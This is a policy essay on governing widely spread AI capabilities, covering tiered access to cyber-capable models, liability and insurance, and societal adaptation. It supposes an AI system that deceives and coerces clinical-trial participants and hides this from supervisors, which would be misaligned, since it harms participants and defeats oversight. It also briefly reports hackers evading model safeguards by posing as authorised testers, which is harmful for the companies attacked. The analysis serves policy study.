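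The safeguards make the model only slightly less useful to other users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of scientific research, the November restricted-access version scored 75.3% and the public version 74.6%. A provider can therefore offer a model to millions of people while withholding a narrow set of abilities from almost all of them.

### Tiers of permission

By October, Anthropic had replaced the single list of partners with an application process. The *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the highest.

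| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

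An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security measures. Higher tiers require more evidence. For example, a small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may have to show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

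Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and election interference, in every tier. It normally requires members to let it retain their data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. According to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm who the applicant is or fears that a government could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

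OpenAI started with a larger group. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, announced that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks because it thought that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate.

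OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the company's general models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI tested models on requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

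Removing the filters made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests, because the model itself still refused them. This lets OpenAI give a large group more freedom for routine defence and reserve the abilities closest to an attacker's for a smaller group.

### Many users, few providers

Two separate numbers determine whether structured access works: how many people use the capability, and how many providers offer it.

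A single provider can serve millions of users because software does most of the monitoring. The main difficulty with this monitoring is false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 users is malicious, and a monitor flags 99% of malicious users and 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 99 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones. A large company could pay people to check these roughly 10,000 cases, but if it closed every flagged account automatically, about 99% of the closed accounts would belong to innocent users.

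A growing number of providers is a much bigger problem, because an attacker rejected by one can go to another. If each of M providers restricts the capability with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that all of them do is q^M. The middle column of the table shows this probability when q is 90%, and the last column shows the q needed to keep it at 90%.

| Providers | Chance that all restrict access | Reliability needed from each |
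|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

Providers influence one another. By June, Axios found that Anthropic and OpenAI were converging on selective access, and one government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory. If twenty providers belonged to three blocs that each acted as one, and each bloc had a 90% chance of restricting access, the chance that all twenty providers would restrict it would be 0.9^3, or 73%, compared with 12% if each provider decided independently.

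However, competition can discourage the leading companies from restricting a capability, because a rival that offers it freely can win the customers they turn away. When OpenAI launched its access programme in early 2026, it already expected many providers to offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight models.

The Chinese company Z.ai showed both tendencies in August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it announced GLM-5.3, a model that matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected partners access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about Glasswing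 but also presented the model as a challenge to restricted access.

After two weeks of structured access, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. It had planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the model after release.

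A provider may also realise only late that it has something to restrict. In *GLM-5.3*, the notes that accompany the model's download, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected late in training.

Shevlane's proposal for a central hub could reduce the number of separate decisions. Many developers, including universities that can't afford to run their own service, would place their models on one platform, whose experts would decide who may use each model. Fifty developers that used the hub would count as a single provider in the formula. But the hub wouldn't stop other developers from publishing their weights, and a mistake by its staff would affect every model on the platform.

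### Stolen access and stolen models

Even a lone provider can lose control of who uses its model. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release, partly through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Every approved organisation brings in staff and suppliers the provider has never met, so leaks become more likely as a programme grows. This is one reason Anthropic limits its higher tiers to 75 and 25 users.

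Criminals can also steal an honest customer's access. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes an activist hacker who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software connect to the service, in a campaign against several victims. An identity check at sign-up can't catch someone who takes over an account later. Anthropic's Defense Access therefore accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not accept them at all. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with physical security keys.

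A provider can cancel a stolen access key but not a stolen copy of the model's weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers have more incentive to steal weights as models become more powerful and costly, and that theft is easier than it looks because attackers can compress the files to a much smaller size.

The research institute RAND considers the knowledge of how to build a model harder to protect than the weights, because it is spread across an organisation. RAND identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a model they can access. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each customer may ask, but a competitor with enough accounts could get around this limit.

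### Telling criminals from defenders

Security work is hard to monitor because a company testing its own defences asks for much the same help as someone breaking in. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that OALABS researchers uncovered. A hacker with little apparent skill claimed to be an authorised tester and broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged ten rule violations.

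Uren concludes that nobody can separate legitimate from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is a losing battle. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from this case alone, because the hacker used models available to ordinary customers. Under a vetting programme, applicants would have to supply the missing context, such as proof that they run a real testing business. This would not stop a dishonest employee of an approved firm, but it would have seriously hindered a lone hacker with no such business. Uren's stronger point is that the hacker could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer.

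Stricter filters would not solve the problem, because a filter that caught more impostors would also reject more of the defenders it is supposed to help. Frontier models already refuse a large share of many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Developers can also give customers a model's results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in a company's code and suggest repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. The customer's intent therefore matters less, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who gets hold of someone else's code. This restriction also limits defenders to the tasks the product's designers anticipated.

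### The case for a delay

Supporters of structured access can accept most of these limits because they don't need the restrictions to last forever. Anthropic presents Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models become widely available or reach criminals. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute puts recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

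The delay also gets shorter as the number of providers grows. Suppose each provider of a capability would keep it restricted for 50 months on average, with the same chance of giving up in any month. The restriction fails when the first provider gives up. With M providers, that takes 50/M months on average, which is ten months for five providers, two and a half for twenty and one for fifty. Persuading a reluctant provider to wait is most valuable while there are few others, because once there are dozens, another will probably release the capability soon.

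Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that even a short delay can do more harm than good. Skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, and the rest can use open-weight models without safety training. Defenders have more to gain from better AI because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Restricting the best closed models would therefore mainly hold back defenders. Saxe would make these models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and would also have American companies publish stronger open-weight models.

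Saxe's argument depends partly on the claim that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services that watch them, but evidence from August suggests that many do. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security group examined records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online and found that the hackers mostly used closed models. Careless hackers are probably overrepresented in such a sample, and more careful ones may well prefer to run a model on their own machines. The same records show hackers easily getting past the safeguards, which strengthens the case for checking who the customers are and weakens Saxe's case for relying on monitoring.

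### Small defenders and concentrated power

Saxe's argument is stronger when it concerns the defenders who are left out. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is in a weaker position to lobby than a bank. Z.ai likewise argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have these tools. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

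The companies have since widened access. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, and the company has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds the company's models into products defenders already use. Access also costs less. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, and charges $8 for Mythos 5.2. Smaller organisations may still struggle to produce the evidence required for the higher tiers, and an honest firm in a country whose government Anthropic distrusts may not get access at all.

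Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replies that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no control over how others use it. Sharing that control would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. He also doubts that less powerful people gain the most from free distribution, since an employee, for example, can't use AI surveillance software on the boss.

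Government involvement doesn't guarantee that defenders keep their access, as Mythos users found during the American ban in June. For now, the companies make most of the decisions and also profit from selling access. Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

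## Liability: making those who cause harm pay

Licensing, inspection and structured access all require somebody to decide in advance who may do what. Liability leaves that decision to each actor. Anyone may train or run a model, but whoever causes harm has to pay for it. Courts already handle accidents among millions of drivers and businesses this way.

Liability has a large advantage when there are many capable actors, because courts deal only with those whose conduct has led to harm, while a licensing office has to keep a file on every actor. If a million actors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in a year, the office has a million files and the courts have about 100 cases.

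Liability also draws on what actors know about their own risks. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers understand frontier AI better than any government agency, so an agency's rules will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A developer that expects to pay for harm has to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, including methods no regulator has thought of. Economists would tax carbon emissions because every tonne does about the same damage. Weil thinks liability suits AI better than a tax, since nobody can easily price a laboratory's decisions in advance, but victims will often be able to trace harm to a particular system.

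### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

As the number of actors grows, some of these considerations favor liability more strongly and others favor regulation. A regulator can't study thousands of actors closely, so relying on what they know themselves makes more sense, and liability saves more on administration. But small actors are less able to pay and harder to find. Shavell considers existing practice broadly sensible, with liability as the main control on everyday accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. Shavell's *A Model of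 the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) implies that neither tool is always better and that governments should generally use both.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm that owns $100 million and causes $1 billion of harm loses $100 million, the same as if it had caused $100 million of harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell worked out how this changes the behaviour of firms and individuals who can't pay in full. He gives the simplest version of the formula in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

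Suppose that an actor with assets y might cause harm h. It can spend x on care, which reduces the probability of harm, p(x). The cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

but the actor can't lose more than it owns, so it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. If y is less than h, the actor stops too soon. It adds care until another dollar saves only a dollar of its own expected loss, which happens when −p′(x) × y = 1. Society would gain from further care until −p′(x) × h = 1.

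Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it saves society 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year. A firm that could pay the whole $1 billion saves the same amount, so it takes the precaution. A firm with $100 million in assets saves only $0.5 million, because it can't pay more than it has, so it skips the precaution. The break-even point is $400 million in assets.

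The smaller firm is also too willing to take on risky projects. Without the precaution, its activity causes $10 million of expected harm a year, but the firm expects to pay only $1 million, so it will go ahead with any project that earns more than $1 million a year.

These results assume strict liability, under which an actor pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court regards the $2 million precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it is not liable and saves 1% of its assets instead of 0.5%.

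| Firm's assets | Yearly value of the precaution under strict liability | Yearly value under negligence | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Yes, under both |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Only under negligence |
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $100,000 | $500 | $1,000 | No |

Negligence therefore works better for firms of moderate wealth, as Shavell proves more generally. But a negligence rule depends on the court knowing which precautions are reasonable. Weil prefers strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, and a developer that only has to follow established practice has little reason to look for better precautions.

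### What growing numbers change

As a capability gets cheaper, the typical actor has less to lose. A company that spends $100 million on a training run probably has substantial assets, but someone who spends $1,000 may own very little. A precaution that saves society $5 million a year is worth only $500 a year to a person who has $100,000 to lose.

It also gets harder to establish who caused the harm. Let s be the share of cases in which victims identify the actor, win in court and collect the money. The actor's expected payment falls to s × p(x) × min(y, h). A court could make up for this by raising the award from h to h/s, so that an actor who pays in one case out of ten pays ten times the harm. But the actor must then own at least h/s, so liability can deter fully only if s is at least h/y. The table shows this minimum share for three kinds of defendant.

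| Harm | Individual with $100,000 | Start-up with $100 million | Company with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20% | 0.02% | Almost zero |
| $50 million | Impossible | 50% | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | Impossible | Impossible | 1% |
| $1 trillion | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

For anonymous defendants, s may be close to zero. Foreign defendants can be just as hard to reach, because a court's judgment has little effect if the defendant's home country won't enforce it. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

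Many harms will also have several contributors, such as the developer of a model, a firm that modified it, a company that hosted it and the person who used it. Suppose any one of four rich contributors could take the $2 million precaution above, and the court would split the $1 billion equally among them. The precaution is then worth only $1.25 million to each, so none of them takes it. The law can instead let victims collect the full amount from any one contributor. This helps when one of them is rich, but Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it would increase the largest payable harm less than tenfold.

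Liability can therefore still work with very large numbers of actors where harms are modest, traceable and insurable. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, for instance, the customer knows whom to sue and the loss is small enough for the defendant to pay. A catastrophe does not meet these conditions, even when only a few companies could cause one.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have survived only if investors gave them more money. The leading start-ups have grown since then, so those figures are already dated. Yet a $1 trillion catastrophe would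 be fifty times as large as that judgment and would use up nearly all the $1.1 trillion surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Halving a 1% chance of such a catastrophe is worth $5 billion to society but only $100 million to a firm that can pay at most $20 billion, so the firm has some reason to be careful, but far too little.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the ability to pay is not the main problem. Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets and ignores future profits and everything else its leaders care about. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. They believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's future, and the fear of falling behind influences them more than the risk of a rare accident.

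### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the legal system. He proposes collecting earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been much worse. Victims would receive punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for their losses.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million,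 a hundredth of that expected loss.

The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every use of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion to have the same effect, which brings back the problem of defendants who can't pay. Weil's method extends liability to larger risks, but it still works only on rich defendants and would do little to deter a start-up with $100 million.

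Weil's proposal also depends on there being near misses before any catastrophe. If developers expect catastrophe to come without warning, they have no smaller lawsuits to fear. They might also prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore base the extra damages on how much precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

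A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such estimates, and that a jury has at least seen how a particular system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, have no precedent for basing them on an unrealised risk, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because with a statute, companies could know what to expect before the first accident.

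Weil wrote the 2024 commentary in reply to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators are ready. They worry that courts adapt too slowly, that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits, and that strict liability will discourage innovation. Weil replies that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. To deal with overconfidence, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, and still included it in Harvard Law School's February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

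### Compulsory insurance

An actor that can't pay $1 billion may be able to pay an insurance premium. Suppose the law requires the firm with $100 million to insure against the full $1 billion. A fair premium is $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, the firm will spend $2 million on it to save $5 million on the premium.

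If the insurer can't check how much care the firm takes, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. The firm then has no financial reason to take even the cheap precautions it would have taken to protect its own $100 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore make accidents more likely, as Shavell proves in general for full coverage.

Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who expect insurers to struggle to price the risks of individual AI companies because they have had trouble pricing the risk of cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers can require specific protections as a condition of coverage, as cyber insurers do with secure logins. They can also charge more for larger operations, which discourages risky activity even if it does little to encourage care.

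Insurers have a mixed record with new catastrophes. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums. Life insurers got through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but property insurers lost heavily because they had failed to recognise how exposed they were. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they know about but fail badly with those they haven't considered.

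The number of policyholders matters too. Trout expects little from a broad mandate that makes many developers and users buy around $100 million of cover each, because insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and spend little on monitoring each customer. Trout would instead require only the few companies at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't insure themselves through a subsidiary, because that would add no independent check. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer so much. Those Trout consulted might provide a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the insured amount, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance.

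For millions of actors, car insurance is the closer model. It covers modest harms, and many places also require drivers to insure themselves against uninsured motorists. But cars have number plates and registered owners, while someone can download a model without telling anybody. Compulsory insurance also shuts out people who can't afford the premium, even if what they want to do would be worth the risk. Shavell considers requiring a minimum level of assets instead. This doesn't weaken the incentive to take care, but it excludes even more people, and only the rich would qualify to use a dangerous AI capability.

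### Shared pools and caps

Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring a small number of companies against very large losses. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance but limited their liability, leaving society to bear any losses above the limit. Operators later formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers.

Trout favours a similar mutual for frontier AI developers. The developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology, and each would benefit when another became safer. If they failed to form one, the government could require insurers to cover them jointly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors would take on part of the risk, and a rule that would spread a bankrupt developer's unpaid damages across the rest of the industry.

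That last rule becomes less effective as the number of developers grows. If thirty developers shared the shortfall equally, each would pay about 3% of it and would have some reason to insist on common standards. Each of 5,000 developers would pay only 0.02% and could safely ignore what the others did. A pool also collects nothing from actors who never join.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because it caps liability. Governments know how to make nuclear plants safe through regulation, so they can limit liability there, but they have no such rules for advanced AI. A cap has the same effect on a rich company as a lack of assets would. With a cap of $300 million, the $2 million precaution is worth only $1.5 million to a company that could have paid the full $1 billion, so the company skips it. Trout is less worried, arguing that beyond some level of damages, raising the cap no longer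 changes what companies do.

### Developers of open-weight models

When a user who causes harm is poor or anonymous, a court could hold the developer who published the model liable. Shavell's analysis suggests that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets to lose and can control the person who causes the harm.

A large company that publishes a model's weights has the assets to pay damages, but it controls the model only before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, test what users could do with the model, or decide not to publish. Afterwards it can't withdraw the model or stop anyone from modifying it. Liability would therefore work almost entirely by influencing the decision to release.

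The effect on that decision could be large, because the developer would be liable for harm caused by any user. If a million people download a model and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of using it to cause $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer that gives the model away earns no direct revenue to offset this. That is a good reason not to publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, but liability could also prevent the release of a generally useful model whose benefits to other people exceed the harm. Weil's subsidies might correct this, though a government would first have to work out which models deserved them.

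Courts would also have to decide how far responsibility extends. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But suppose Chinese laboratories learned from Meta's model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system caused an accident. Meta's release would have contributed to the harm, but a court probably wouldn't make Meta pay. Weil concludes that open models may need direct regulation as well.

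As more developers publish capable models, holding them liable for releasing those models faces the same limits as holding users liable for misusing them. A volunteer or small laboratory may have few assets, and a foreign company may have none within the court's reach. A defendant can also argue that the attacker would have succeeded with someone else's model.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software. Lawmakers updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that anyone who offers software commercially, including AI, will be liable for the damage it causes without proof of fault, as makers of physical goods already are. The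 maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill.

The directive makes it easier to sue over modest, traceable harms, but it has important gaps. It covers physical injury but not lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so a customer whose AI agent makes a disastrous payment would need another legal basis for a claim. Because the directive focuses on commercial suppliers, it may also not cover a hobbyist who gives a model away.

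The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and sell an AI system. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who should pay when an AI agent causes harm during testing, before it goes on the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties disagree over whether to revive the rules.

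Weil (2024) describes US liability law for AI harms as based mainly on negligence. Victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and not building the AI system doesn't count as one. Courts could apply strict liability by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. State legislatures could also require courts to do this. The new state laws on frontier developers focus on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits.

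American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until policies came up for renewal. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

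Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions would also cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

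These changes mostly affect everyday harms, because ordinary policies never covered the worst ones. Trout notes that these policies already exclude acts of war, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. But everyday harms are the ones that liability handles best when there are many actors. A small firm with $1 million in assets and $10 million of insurance can pay for an $8 million accident. If its insurer excludes AI, the firm may take more care because its own money is at stake, but the victims of such an accident could recover at most $1 million.

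## Adapting society to widespread capability

Liability does little against an attacker whom nobody can identify, and licences and access controls do little once a capability has spread beyond the firms they cover. Adaptation is meant for these situations. Bernardi and colleagues call the controls on developers and users capability-modifying, because they change which AI systems exist or who gets them. Adaptation changes the rest of society instead.

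The distinction comes from climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Road safety is another precedent. Speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain without any attempt to limit the number of drivers.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

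Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three, with a different kind of measure for each.

A criminal might use a language model to write personalised fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.

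If the criminal gets the files anyway and sells them to a hostile government, remedies limit the damage. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The company's government can also discourage engineers from working for the buyer, since written designs are often useless without people who know how to apply them.

A simple formula shows how the three kinds of measure combine. If N capable actors each attempt a attacks a year, a share s of the attacks succeed, and each success costs L, the expected yearly harm is

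N × a × s × L

Avoidance lowers a, defence lowers s and remedies lower L. If N rises from thirty to a million and the new actors behave like the old ones, the product of a, s and L has to fall by a factor of about 33,000 to keep the harm constant. Split equally, that requires about a 32-fold reduction in each term, which is difficult but more plausible than a 33,000-fold reduction in any one of them. Some defences also work equally well against any number of attackers. For example, once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, an exploit for that flaw no longer works against it, however many people have the exploit.

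Societies have to choose these measures repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, selects a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked, and they define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring each country's resilience by looking at its vulnerability (for instance, its reliance on digital services), its ability to cope with a shock, and its preparations for later ones.

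The trial assessment of Australia suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But the assessors found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and without a benchmark they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough.

### The adaptation buffer

Adaptation takes time, and *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy writer Helen Toner, argues that the falling cost of AI leaves a limited period for it. Toner distinguishes the frontier, which stays expensive, from a fixed capability that a government might also want to control, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. A fixed capability may need a huge computing cluster at first but only a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Preventing terrorist misuse means controlling fixed capabilities.

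Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To defend against hacking, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, get the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and plan for recovery from a major attack. To defend against engineered disease, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund antivirals that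 work on many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as examples and leaves the actual list to specialists.

The buffer can be lengthened at either end. Restrictions can postpone the date when a capability becomes widely available, and better forecasts can give people an earlier start. If preparation takes P months, a forecast comes F months before the first demonstration, and the capability takes another G months to spread, society is exposed for

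P − (F + G)

months. With 24 months of preparation, six months of warning and a six-month gap, the exposure lasts a year. A month of earlier warning is worth as much as a month of restriction, as long as people act on the forecast. That is a large condition, since Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Toner doesn't promise the strategy will succeed. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

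### The case against extraordinary intervention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are warier of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They also argue that controls on a model can't be the main defence against misuse, because the model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a marketer and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems can stop the fraud even when the model lacks that context, and they work whichever model the fraudster used.

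The journalist Derek Thompson admires that essay but doubts that history is a safe guide. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considers the possibility that AI will start to improve itself and develop dangerous abilities faster than laws can follow. In their reply, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that Thompson's position implies extraordinary government intervention, and they give three criteria for recognising it:

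- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They treat these criteria as matters of degree. The more of them a measure meets, the stronger its justification has to be, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. The American ban on Mythos in June 2026 was extraordinary by all three criteria. The duties in the EU's AI Act meet the first two but came through ordinary legislation. A lawsuit against a user who has caused harm meets none.

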